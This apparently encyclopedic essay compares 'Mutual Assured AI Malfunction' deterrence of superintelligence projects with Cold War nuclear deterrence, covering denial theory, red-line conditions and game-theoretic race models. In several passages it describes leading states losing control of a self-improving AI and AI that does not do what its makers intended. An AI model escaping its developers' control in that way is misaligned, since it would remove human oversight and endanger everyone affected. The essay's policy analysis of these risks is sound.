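# Deterrence by denial as a strategy for superintelligence, compared with Cold War mutually assured destruction

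## Denial, punishment and the case for deterring superintelligence

Deterrence by denial is a strategy for preventing an action by convincing whoever might take it that the attempt will fail. It became a standard idea in military planning during the Cold War, mostly for defending territory. In 2025 it entered the debate over superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state using the strategy would warn its rivals that it will disable any of their AI projects that comes close to yielding decisive power. The best-known version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), takes its name and part of its reasoning from mutually assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. But MAD deters a state from attacking through fear of retaliation, while MAIM would deter it from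 pursuing superintelligence by convincing it that its project will fail.

### Two ways to deter

*Understanding Deterrence* (Mazarr, 2018) defines deterrence as discouraging or restraining someone, usually a state, from taking an unwanted action, and distinguishes it from compellence, the effort to force an actor to do something. By these definitions, a warning not to begin an AI project is deterrence, while an order to shut down one already running looks more like compellence.

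The American political scientist Glenn Snyder wrote that deterrence acts on an enemy's intentions, whereas defence reduces the enemy's capability to do harm. Yamashita builds on this contrast in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*. A state with a secret means of wrecking a rival's data centre could use it to stop a project, but the rival will not be deterred until it suspects that such a means exists.

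Snyder also divided deterrence into denial and punishment. He drew the distinction in a Princeton research monograph in January 1959 and returned to it in an article in 1960. His book *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) took up the wider problem of balancing deterrence against defence. Rushby (2025), in *An introduction to deterrence by denial*, quotes the article's definition of denial as "having the capability to deny the other party any gains" from the move in question. Punishment threatens harm that would follow even if the move succeeded.

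Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* illustrates denial with a car owner who fits a theft-prevention device and leaves no valuables inside, so that a thief expects little and looks for an easier target. Coleman's *Deterrence* illustrates punishment with a would-be criminal who decides against a crime for fear of the penalty, even though that fear makes the crime no harder to commit.

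A state practises denial when it stations enough troops on a border to defeat an invasion, and punishment when it threatens to answer the invasion with nuclear weapons or severe economic sanctions. Gallagher points out in *State of Deterrence by Denial* that punishment comes after the aggression, while denial seeks to "deny, degrade, or delay" it more or less as it happens. Delay is useful to a defender who has reinforcements on the way. Its value against an AI project, which can repair the damage and carry on, is far less clear.

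According to Mazarr, most of the classic studies rate denial as more reliable than punishment. Snyder's 1959 comparison, which Yamashita sets out as a table, suggests why. A threatened punishment may be terrible, but the state making the threat will probably hesitate to carry it out because doing so invites similar destruction in return. The enemy also finds the damage hard to estimate. Denial threatens less harm, but the enemy can be fairly sure of meeting it and can roughly estimate the losses. Troops in the path of an invasion are also evidence that the defender values the ground they stand on. Rushby, however, summarises an argument by the defence analysts Bryan Clark and Dan Patt for abandoning the concept of deterrence by denial, partly because it is vague and partly because it may not be feasible against aggression short of open war.

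Denial has these advantages only when it would probably work. When it might fail, it is harder to distinguish from punishment, and Snyder himself conceded that the distinction is not absolutely sharp. His example was the American army in Western Europe, which could not have held any territory that the Soviet Union was willing to take with full force. Mazarr explains that the army still deterred an attack because the attacker would have had to kill Americans, put American prestige at stake and attack on too large a scale to pass it off as a quick land grab. All of that made a nuclear reply more likely, so much of the weak force's deterrent effect came from the threat of punishment.

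MAIM has a similar structure. Its threats begin with interference in the AI project but extend to assets unrelated to AI, at which point a state is threatening punishment. MAIM also differs from the Cold War examples in where denial takes place. An army defending territory waits for the enemy to come to it, whereas a state that wants to keep a rival from building superintelligence would have to damage something inside the rival's own country.

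### Why a rival's superintelligence might look like a threat to survival

Three Americans proposed MAIM in March 2025: Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Their case for it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) starts from how they expect superintelligence to arrive.

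They call that process an intelligence recursion: fully autonomous AI research and development, in which a population of AI systems designs the next generation. This differs from research in which AI only assists people. They imagine one AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, copied 10,000 times, which would supply the labour of a million researchers. They assume a much smaller effect on progress, a tenfold speedup, but that would still fit a decade of AI development into a year. A rival that started level and kept to the old pace would be nine years behind after one year. If the cycle ran fast enough and did not soon level off, it could become what the mathematician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion. The figures are illustrations, not forecasts, but they explain the urgency, since a recursion might turn a narrow lead into one that a competitor cannot close.

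Hendrycks and colleagues think of superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military innovation. They distinguish two degrees of advantage that the leading state could gain if it kept control of its superintelligence. Subnuclear dominance would let it subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, perhaps with a cyberweapon that destroys a country's critical infrastructure in a single attack. A strategic monopoly would upset the nuclear balance itself. AI might find missile submarines in the open ocean, locate every mobile launcher or make missile defence work, and any of these would weaken the second-strike forces that now protect a nuclear power from attack. The losing side's survival would then depend on what the winner chose to do.

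The leading state could instead lose control of its AI. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as the likely outcome of a recursion run at full speed under existing safeguards. They argue that the safeguards for present systems are only partly reliable, and that nobody can test the later stages of a recursion at scale without risking the loss of control that the test is meant to prevent. They also expect competition to make governments reckless. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, but leaders who fear losing an AI race might accept a 10 percent or greater chance of catastrophe. A rival would bear that risk without having any say in it, so even a government that completely trusted the leading state's intentions would have a reason to stop the project.

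The argument's strength is that both outcomes look like threats to survival, so a rival need not work out which one is coming before it decides to act. But the case for a strategic monopoly rests on a list of weapons that AI might produce, with no estimate of how likely any of them is or how long it would take to build. Hendrycks and colleagues also allow for a middle outcome, in which an American project keeps control of its recursion but gets neither superintelligence nor a superweapon, and the balance of power hardly changes. They still expect China to condemn the attempt as a severe escalation.

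Deterrence depends less on which of these outcomes is correct than on which one governments believe. Mazarr treats the perceptions of the state being deterred as the most important factor in whether deterrence succeeds, above the objective military balance. Here, the beliefs of the state making the threat matter too. A government that thinks superintelligence is decades off, or expects it to be one more useful technology, has little reason to attack anyone's data centres, and its rivals have little reason to fear that it will.

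### The claim that MAIM already exists

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as both a description of the existing situation and a proposal. They argue that states can spy on one another's AI projects and sabotage them fairly easily, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. A state bidding for dominance must therefore assume that competitors will disable its project before it is complete, since only one rival needs to find the risk unacceptable. In their view, deterrence requires only that states recognise this situation, without lengthy treaty negotiations, and it may produce a stalemate that postpones superintelligence.

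It is hard to tell whether Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already exists. In the abstract they write that it "already describes the strategic picture" of the AI powers, in the executive summary that the world is "already approaching" such a dynamic, and in the introduction that a parallel form of deterrence "could emerge". Data centres may well be vulnerable already, but this deters a rival only if it also expects an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this when they say that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge.

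The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned of extinction from AI, questions the default claim in *Refining MAIM* (2025). Its researcher David Abecassis asks why, if states are so ready to stop one another, nobody had yet seen threats or sabotage aimed at halting AI progress, apart from export controls. A defender of MAIM could reasonably answer that no project had come close enough to the danger, but that answer makes the default regime a prediction about how governments will behave under conditions that have not yet arisen.

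MAIM is one part of a wider strategy that also includes keeping AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and strengthening a country's economy and armed forces. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed the full strategy as an alternative to three others.

One alternative is to leave AI alone, with no testing requirements, no controls on chip exports and no limits on the open release of models. Supporters of this approach hold that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that attackers have the advantage in biological weapons and in attacks on infrastructure, because a cure takes longer to develop than a pathogen and infrastructure software can go unpatched for years. Their reply applies mostly to terrorists, so it supports controls on chips and models more than it supports mutual sabotage.

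Another alternative is a voluntary moratorium, under which the major powers would pause development once tests revealed a hazardous capability. Hendrycks and colleagues object that armed forces want hazardous capabilities. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret, and they expect states to break any treaty that isn't backed by a threat of force. The verification problem also weakens the case for MAIM, because a state that cannot tell whether its rival has paused will also struggle to tell when sabotage is warranted.

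The last is a bid for monopoly. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had suggested a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. A less popular variant would pool the work in an international consortium. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a compound in the American desert, visible to satellites and open to attack, and doubt that China would wait for the result without acting. Here their argument depends most on the default claim. A bid for monopoly is self-defeating if China can and would cripple the project. Otherwise, their objection is much weaker, though the danger of losing control remains.

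The idea of using force against data centres predates 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, called in TIME magazine in 2023 for an international moratorium on frontier AI development. According to Abecassis, he wanted signatories to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement violated it. His moratorium therefore had the enforcement that Hendrycks and colleagues complain is missing. It differed from MAIM mainly in sequence and scope. Yudkowsky wanted an agreement first, with force to back it, and a ban on frontier development as such. MAIM starts with threats and leaves ordinary commercial AI undisturbed until somebody seeks dominance. Both plans assume that outsiders can see some level of progress coming and interrupt it in time.

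### Seven conditions

Abecassis tests that assumption by asking what any deterrent needs in order to work. He draws on Mazarr, who names three conditions: how badly the other side wants to act, how clear everyone is about what is forbidden and what will follow, and whether the other side believes in the defender's capability and will. Mazarr also insists on reassurance. In the crises over Berlin and Cuba, American leaders ended up taking steps to convince the Soviet Union that it would be secure without aggression, and he thinks that some such step is almost always part of success. Abecassis leaves assurances and inducements mostly to later research and concentrates on the threat. His checklist has seven items, which in plain words are these:

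1. **The line must cover the danger.** A red line is the point whose crossing triggers a response, and a rival must have no way to the forbidden result that avoids it. In Abecassis's worked example, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, this comes almost free, because nobody can invade an island without starting an invasion. AI research has no such obvious first step.

2. **The state making the threat must be able to see a crossing.** An invasion fleet is hard to hide. What a cluster of chips is computing is another matter, and a foreign government has to judge it from a distance.

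3. **It must be able to tell its rival clearly where the line is.** The United States keeps its response over Taiwan deliberately vague, but the act it wants to prevent is plain enough. With AI even the description of the act is in dispute.

4. **The rival must believe that the threat can work.** For denial this means an ability to stop the project, which is a good deal more than an ability to damage it.

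5. **The rival must believe that the state would really do it.** An attack on another power's AI industry would cost the attacker something too, possibly a war.

6. **The threatened cost must outweigh the expected gain.** If leaders see superintelligence as the way to permanent security, the gain is enormous. Sabotage that is certain to succeed takes the gain away, whereas sabotage that only delays the project leaves most of it in place, and the state making the threat then has to reach for punishment.

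7. **The rival must respond to costs and benefits at all.** Perfect rationality is unnecessary; its leaders need only weigh consequences before they act. Abecassis sees a complication in the fact that private firms do most of the work, because a government may let them press on towards superintelligence for fear that any interference would spoil its chance of winning.

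## Mutually assured destruction and how a threat of denial differs from it

By the late 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after being attacked first, and both governments knew it. This condition is called mutually assured destruction (MAD). Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is modeled on that standoff, but it is meant to deter bids for AI dominance instead of nuclear attacks. Rivals would sabotage such a bid before it succeeded, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an attack.

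### How MAD worked

The ability to retaliate after a surprise attack, known as second-strike capability, depended on keeping different kinds of weapons in different places. The United States had missiles in hardened silos, bombers that could take off at short notice and submarines hidden at sea. In a surprise attack, the Soviet Union might have caught many of the bombers on the ground and wrecked many of the silos, but it could not have found all the submarines at once. It built the same three kinds of force, with more of its warheads on land.

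Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, tried to quantify how much retaliation was enough, a standard he called assured destruction. In 1965 he told Congress that the Soviet Union would cease to be a major power for many years if it lost a quarter to a third of its population and about two-thirds of its industry. By 1968 he had lowered the standard to between a fifth and a quarter of the population and half of the industry. Nobody had measured what losses Soviet leaders would tolerate, and the numbers were based in large part on the diminishing returns from adding warheads. Pentagon analysts estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill about 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy about three-quarters of Soviet industry. Doubling that to 800 would raise the deaths to about 39 percent but add almost nothing to the industrial damage, because the big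 industrial cities would already have been destroyed.

Those estimates help to explain why neither side gained by striking first. A surprise attack that destroyed 600 of a country's 1,000 such warheads would be a success by ordinary military standards, but the remaining 400 would be more than enough to meet McNamara's standard. To prevent retaliation on that scale, the attacker would have to destroy nearly all the warheads at once, without ever having rehearsed the attack. A government that trusts its weapons to survive also has less reason to fire them in a panic over a doubtful radar warning.

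Neither superpower was fully content with this arrangement. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, acknowledges that both experimented with first-strike weapons and doctrines for fighting a nuclear war, though he thinks senior leaders always recognised that large-scale nuclear strikes were futile. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, credit nuclear deterrence with a central role in keeping the superpowers out of total war. No one can know how the Cold War would have gone without nuclear weapons, but neither side used them on the other.

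The United States and the Soviet Union kept building nuclear weapons under MAD. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in the late 1960s and the Soviet one at about 40,000 in the 1980s, while Britain, France and China acquired their own arsenals. MAD gave nobody a reason to stop, since extra warheads made it more likely that enough would survive a first strike to retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAD "once restrained the nuclear arms race", which is hard to reconcile with those numbers. Negotiated limits, including the 1972 treaty on missile defences, did more to restrain it.

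This matters because MAIM is supposed to stop states from building superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that under MAD, a state may own nuclear weapons and crosses the red line only when it launches them. The one exception they allow is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty makes building the weapons the red line for countries outside the five recognised nuclear powers. MAIM therefore most resembles the effort to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons through inspections, sanctions and, occasionally, plans for preventive strikes.

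### Denial in Cold War Europe

The Cold War also had a large and expensive example of deterrence by denial. Once the Soviet Union could destroy American cities, it was harder to believe that the United States would answer an invasion of West Germany with nuclear war. NATO therefore wanted enough ordinary troops, tanks and aircraft to stop an invasion where it began.

NATO never had as many divisions as it wanted. At Lisbon in 1952 the allies set a goal of roughly 96, found that they could not afford it, and spent the next decade relying heavily on plans to use nuclear weapons early. In 1967 they adopted a strategy of flexible response. NATO would first try direct defence, which meant defeating an attack at whatever level the enemy had chosen to fight. If that failed, it would escalate deliberately, and as a last resort it would launch a general nuclear attack. Direct defence was a threat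 of denial and the general nuclear attack was a threat of punishment. The strategy combined them so that Soviet planners had to consider both.

Experts argued until the end of the Cold War about whether NATO's conventional forces could have held against an invasion. They may not have needed to hold indefinitely. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1983 that governments start conventional wars when they expect a quick victory, and that the prospect of a long war of attrition usually deters them. On that view, NATO only needed to be able to slow an invasion down to deter it.

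MAIM resembles a threat of denial more than it resembles MAD, because it targets the attempt itself, or at least the machines and people behind it. Delay might be enough here too, if superintelligence is attractive because it offers a fast leap ahead of everyone else. The analogy weakens after the first strike, however, since a stalled army has usually lost soldiers and equipment it needs to try again, while an AI project may be able to repair the damage.

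Location is a weaker contrast than it seems, because even a defensive alliance expected to practise denial on enemy territory. In 1984 NATO adopted a plan to strike Soviet reinforcements deep in Eastern Europe before they reached the front. However, NATO would have launched these strikes only after the other side had started a war.

The bigger difference is how much the deterring state still has to decide. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller observes that denial usually consists of things a state has already done, such as hardening a target, so their effect is "baked in" before the enemy makes up its mind. Punishment depends on what the state chooses to do later. NATO's divisions mostly provided this first kind of deterrence, because soldiers under attack can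 be expected to shoot back. A state practising MAIM has to make a fresh decision, in peacetime, to attack a nuclear power, so although it aims at denial, its threat is hard to believe for the same reason that a threat of punishment is.

### MAD and MAIM point by point

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in September 2025, six months after the original paper, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety respond to critics who had held MAIM to the standards of MAD. They call the parallel with MAD "pedagogical" and say the argument for MAIM rests on features peculiar to AI. They describe MAD as built around retaliation and MAIM as pre-emption, and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

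| | MAD | NATO's conventional defence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Nuclear attack | Invasion of Western Europe | A bid for AI dominance, especially by an intelligence recursion |
| When the threat takes effect | After the attack | During the invasion | Before the project is complete |
| Who uses force first | The attacker | The invader | The state making the threat |
| What the force must achieve | Intolerable damage to the attacker's country | Defeat of the invasion, or at least of a quick victory | Failure or long delay of the project |
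| Need for retaliation | Essential | Useful as a backup | None, according to Hendrycks and Khoja |
| Need to know who struck | Essential | Obvious in practice | None, according to Hendrycks and Khoja |
| Success | Nobody uses the weapons | Nobody invades | Dangerous AI projects wait some years, until states can verify one another's restraint |

Hendrycks and colleagues invited the comparison with MAD through the name MAIM and a diagram that sets the two side by side. Still, the clarification answers some objections. Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that made MAD work: a clear red line, a visible attack, certainty about who launched it, weapons that survive to retaliate, retaliation that gets through, weapons that stay under their owner's control, and a shared understanding of all this. They judge that MAIM lacks the red line, the visibility, the attribution and the shared understanding,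 and they consider the other three uncertain.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that reliable retaliation and attribution are requirements for a retaliatory deterrent. They are right about retaliation, because a state that wrecks a rival's training run does not need forces that could survive a first strike by that rival, at least until the rival hits back. But most of the other requirements on the list still apply to deterrence by denial, since they overlap with the conditions that Abecassis sets for any deterrent.

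Hendrycks and colleagues' answer on attribution is only half convincing. A government that expects someone to ruin its project may give up without knowing who, but it must at least know that sabotage is a danger. They recommend cyberattacks that leave few traces, and note that training runs are unpredictable enough to provide cover. But an engineer who blames a failed run on bad luck or faulty chips will run it again. If the attack is meant as a warning, the victim also needs to know who is behind it and what would make the attacks stop. Secrecy does protect the saboteur, because a victim who cannot identify the attacker cannot easily retaliate.

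The fear of nuclear retaliation could deter a state from carrying out its threat under MAIM. Under MAD, a state that has to carry out its threat has already suffered a nuclear attack and has little left to protect, whereas under MAIM it is intact and still has everything to lose. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader might decide to risk American domination through AI rather than risk nuclear war.

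The damage is also less mutual in MAIM. Nuclear war would ruin both superpowers about equally, so neither would want it. If two states destroy each other's leading AI projects, the one that was behind loses less. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for an opponent's queen, which he thinks a state losing the race might gladly do. The leader therefore cannot deter sabotage just by threatening to retaliate in kind.

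Mazarr makes the broadest objection, that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain from a first strike, whereas MAIM would make first strikes the normal way of enforcing the rules. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the temptation to strike comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, and that their proposals would bring some order to it. That is a fair defence of trying to manage the danger, but a government facing a rival's recursion would still do better to act early than to wait, so MAIM still lacks the feature of MAD that Mazarr cares about.

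Under MAD, cities were vulnerable, which made both sides cautious, but retaliatory weapons could survive an attack, so neither side had to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to be vulnerable, as the cities were. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also start from the history of Cold War stability, but they want to make the AI industry resilient, more like the weapons. Nuclear history cannot settle the disagreement, because a data centre for frontier AI is both a valuable target, like a city, and the source of the power that a rival fears, like a weapon.

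### Denial, pre-emption and preventive attack

Calling MAIM pre-emption makes it sound more defensive than it is. A pre-emptive attack targets an enemy who is about to strike, while a preventive attack is meant to stop a shift in power that would make the enemy more dangerous later. Mueller notes that pre-emptive war may be legal but merely preventive war usually is not. A country training an AI system has not ordered an attack and may never do so. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves used the phrase "preventive sabotage" in the abstract of their original paper.

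Hendrycks and Khoja try to close this gap by arguing that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war. In a RAND commentary of March 2025, Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr called a threat to sabotage such a project coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the coercion comes from the state seeking total dominance, and that the saboteur is defending itself. They also expect opinion to shift toward their view as governments come to understand what superintelligence would mean.

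That argument is strongest at the end of a recursion, when a state has declared hostile aims and is about to gain the means to carry them out. It is much weaker a year or two earlier, when the project might stall, stay in responsible hands or produce a useful product. But sabotage is most likely to work at that earlier stage, and a state that waits for evidence that would make its attack look pre-emptive has less time left to stop the project.

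Snyder's definition of denial still fits because it requires only the ability to take away the gains the other side hoped for, regardless of whose territory force is used on or who fires first. The same policy can therefore be deterrence by denial while the rival holds back and preventive attack once the rival goes ahead. Soviet leaders would have started the war if NATO's deterrence had failed, but if MAIM's fails, the state that wanted to avoid a confrontation has to start one or let its threat lapse.

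Mueller's chapter is about deterring preventive attacks on AI projects, so he uses "denial" to mean protecting those projects with active defences, concealment, hardening and spare capacity. Under MAIM, "denial" would therefore describe what both sides are doing at once. The saboteur tries to convince the developer that the project will fail, while the developer tries to convince the saboteur that the sabotage will fail.

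### How small the chance of success must be

A simple calculation shows how much a threat of denial has to accomplish. Suppose a state is deciding whether to try for superintelligence while its rivals threaten sabotage. Let *p* be the chance that it succeeds anyway, *G* what it gains from success, and *L* the investment it loses if it fails. If staying out is worth zero, trying is worthwhile when

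*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* > 0,

or, after rearranging, when *p* is greater than *L* / (*G* + *L*).

With a gain of 100 and a lost investment of 10, the threshold is 10/110, so the saboteur has to convince its rival that the project has less than about a 9 percent chance of success, which sounds achievable. If the gain is 1,000, the threshold drops to 10/1,010, just under 1 percent, and the saboteur must convince its rival that sabotage is about 99 percent certain to work. The numbers are invented and only their proportions matter, but the example illustrates a difficulty in the case for MAIM. The more decisive superintelligence looks, the more reason a state has to stop a rival from building it, but the harder it is to deter that rival by denial.

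Beliefs about *G* therefore matter a great deal. James Fearon, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a broad range of tasks, would not free a state from nuclear deterrence. He thinks a disarming first strike would be too complex to trust without a real-world test, and that the defender could respond with decoys, randomised movements or other ways of delivering a warhead. Leaders who agree with Fearon would see the prize as a large but ordinary advantage, and a moderately reliable threat might deter them. If they instead expect a strategic monopoly, even a threat that is 99 percent reliable may not be enough.

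The example has so far given staying out a value of zero. Suppose instead that a state that stays out runs a 10 percent risk of losing 100 to a rival that goes ahead, which makes staying out worth minus 10. If making the attempt removes that risk, an attempt with no chance of success is also worth minus 10, because the state loses only its investment of 10. The state is indifferent when the chance of success is zero and prefers to try when it is any higher, so denial alone cannot deter it.

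The threshold depends heavily on the assumption that even a failed attempt removes the risk. It might, if the work kept the country close enough behind its rival to catch up. If only success removes the risk, the threshold with a gain of 100 is about 8 percent, not much lower than before. MAIM is also supposed to offer a cheaper remedy, because a state that fears its rival's project could sabotage it without starting its own. This would reassure governments only if each trusted its own ability to sabotage and also feared the other's.

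If the state also expects a punishment of 50 whether or not its project succeeds, the minimum chance of success that justifies pursuing a gain of 100 rises from 9 to about 55 percent.

| Situation, with a lost investment of 10 | Threshold if the gain is 100 | Threshold if the gain is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Denial only | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| Denial, and a punishment of 50 whatever happens | 54.5% | 5.9% |
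| Denial, and a punishment of 50 only if the project fails | 37.5% | 5.7% |
| Denial only, where trying removes a 10% risk of losing 100 | 0% | 0% |
| Denial and a punishment of 50 whatever happens, where trying removes a 10% risk of losing 100 | 45.5% | 5.0% |

The row in which only failure is punished may be the most realistic. Mazarr notes that a side which reached superintelligence before the attack arrived could prevent the attack. The same advantage would presumably protect it from economic or military punishment afterwards. Under MAD, the retaliatory force survives the attack it is meant to punish, whereas a state that wanted to punish a successful superintelligence project could not be sure it would still be able to.

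These figures are expected punishments, so they already account for the chance that a threat is a bluff. For a project with a 5 percent chance of success and a gain of 1,000, without the fear of a rival, the expected punishment must exceed 40.5 to deter the attempt. If leaders think there is only a one-in-ten chance that anybody will carry out the threat, the threatened harm must exceed 405. Nuclear threats can deter even when they are unlikely to be carried out, because the harm is so large. A 1 percent chance of losing 10,000 is an expected loss of 100, enough to cancel a gain of 100 even if success is certain. It is harder to judge whether anyone would believe that a training run carried a 1 percent chance of nuclear war.

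Reassurance deters by making the status quo more attractive. Mueller argues that a state deciding whether to attack compares attacking with the status quo, and he cites Japan in 1941 as a case of desperation leading to a disastrous war. A state deciding whether to race makes a similar comparison. If a believable agreement cut the risk of losing to a rival from 10 percent to 1 percent, the threshold for a gain of 100 would go from zero back up to about 8 percent, restoring most of the saboteur's deterrent without any new weapons.

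### If being sabotaged costs no more than stopping

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr objected in 2025 that a state which gives up its AI project loses about as much as a state whose project is sabotaged, because both end up without the project. If so, the extra loss *L* from trying and failing is close to zero. The threshold *L* / (*G* + *L*) is then also close to zero, so even a very small chance of success is enough to make trying worthwhile.

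In discussing how to deter attacks on AI projects, Mueller makes the related point that denial fails when an actor has little to lose by trying, even if success is unlikely. A frontier AI project is expensive, but the relevant loss is how much worse off a company would be if the project were sabotaged than if the company abandoned it. That difference excludes money already spent, which is gone in both cases.

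The objection is strongest for a project that a government has nearly completed and could not use for anything else. It is weaker if the forbidden activity is narrow, because MAIM is supposed to leave ordinary commercial AI alone, and a company that stopped short of a recursion could keep its customers and most of its data centres. Suppose an attack on the project would also destroy those assets, which are worth 40. The loss from trying and failing is then 50, so for a gain of 100, trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 33 percent. If hackers only spoil one training run, for a loss of 1, that threshold falls to 1 percent. Sabotage this limited is the least likely to start a war, but it also gives the developer the least reason to stop.

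Hendrycks and Khoja quote the objection and do not really contest its accounting. They reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. If a rival is determined to go ahead, mild sabotage would show it that other states are alarmed and prepared to do more. Threats aimed at the most dangerous methods, above all an intelligence recursion, might push it towards safer ones. It would also have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If it hardened its project and refused to negotiate, other states would have evidence of its intentions and could justify stronger measures.

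The reply is partly right. A threat that fails to stop a project may still change how its managers run it, and a slower project gives everyone more time. But the protection a project spends money on also makes it more likely to survive, and a threat of denial depends on keeping that likelihood low. Hardening is also poor evidence of hostile intentions, since a company worried about thieves would do much the same. The reply also changes what MAIM has to achieve. Slowing a rival that has decided to race requires a campaign of sabotage, which might have to last for years.

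Hendrycks and Khoja add that in practice no state would seek dominance at any cost if it expected the full response they describe. That response includes steadily heavier attacks and, beyond them, unspecified "sober next steps". This prediction is reasonable if the later steps would hurt, but then much of the deterrence comes from punishment. The case for deterring superintelligence by denial alone is weaker than the case for MAIM as a whole.

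### What models of the race add

The calculation treats one state's decision in isolation, whereas game theorists model two states that each respond to what they expect from the other. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to develop AGI, and the winner receives *A* while the other receives *B*. Each has an even chance of winning if both choose the same pace, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c* because of the danger.

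A country whose rival is holding back gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) in expected winnings by accelerating. If this gain is more than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each accelerates whatever the other does and both end up worse off than if both had held back. If it is less than *c*, they are in a coordination game, where each country's best reply is to do the same as its rival.

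Suppose the winner gets 100 and the loser 20, and a slower country has a 30 percent chance of winning. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance from 50 to 70 percent, so the temptation to accelerate is 0.2 × 80, or 16. If the danger from accelerating reduces the expected payoff by 10, two cautious countries expect 60 each, but either could get 66 by accelerating alone. Both accelerate and get 50. If the danger reduces it by 20, accelerating alone yields only 56, so mutual caution can last. Each country still needs some assurance that the other is being cautious, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification so heavily.

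This model leaves out sabotage, but it could be added as a change in the odds. If rivals interfere with any country that accelerates, a cautious country's chance of winning goes up. If that chance rises from 30 to 40 percent, the temptation falls from 16 to 8, which turns the first example into a coordination game. If it rises above 50 percent, holding back becomes the better choice whatever the other country does. Abraham and colleagues consider it unlikely that going slower would improve a country's chance of coming first, but sabotage aimed only at countries that accelerate could have that effect, provided the saboteurs could tell who was accelerating. However, the model cannot represent the result that Hendrycks and colleagues hope for, because it assumes that somebody always gets AGI.

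Abraham and colleagues also consider a race over many rounds, with some chance in each that AGI arrives and ends the game. Until then, the countries earn ordinary returns on their AI investments. If those returns are better when both hold back, and AGI seems far enough away, the prospect of losing them can keep both countries cautious. As AGI seems closer, the future returns matter less, so cooperation becomes harder if the temptation to accelerate exceeds the shared danger.

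An article published in January 2026 by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, is more pessimistic. It argues that the logic of MAD no longer holds in a race for AGI, because the winner takes nearly everything while everyone shares the danger. Both governments can know that the technology is unsafe and still rush to deploy it for fear that the other will get there first. The article calls this the "suicide region".

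David Tan derives the idea in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Pre-emption in his paper means deploying AGI before a rival does, with no attack involved. The central result is that a catastrophe that would hurt every player equally does not affect whether going first is better than going second. In a much simplified version, deploying AGI carries a 50 percent chance of a disaster with a payoff of minus 1,000 for each state, and the first to deploy gains 100 if there is no disaster. If a state expects its rival to deploy anyway, waiting is worth minus 500 and going first is worth minus 450. Going first is better by 50, and it would still be better by 50 if the disaster's payoff were minus 10,000.

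According to Tan, the suicide region therefore widens as the harm from ruin increases. The states still decide to race at the same point, but racing has a negative expected value over more of the range. One way he finds to close the region is for the winner to share enough of the prize that coming second is no longer a disaster.

The result depends on the rival deploying regardless of what the first state does. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the shared cost also cancels out when the other country is already accelerating, but it counts in full when the other country is holding back. In the simplified example, too, waiting would be the better choice if it lowered the chance of the rival's deployment below 90 percent and losing the race carried no other penalty. A state that could sabotage its rival might lower the chance that far without relying on anyone's goodwill. The suicide region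 is therefore a good argument against expecting fear of a shared disaster to stop a race, but a weaker one against MAIM, which is supposed to work by making the rival's project fail.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China as players in a single-round prisoner's dilemma that includes sabotage. He finds that mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. This supports the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that rivals have reasons to sabotage one another, but not the hope that the threat alone will be enough, because in Root's equilibrium the sabotage takes place. In his models, repeated rounds, the prospect of "wonder weapons" and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes make the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when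 he adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of the technology and AI that does not do what its makers intended.

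## Deciding which AI development to forbid

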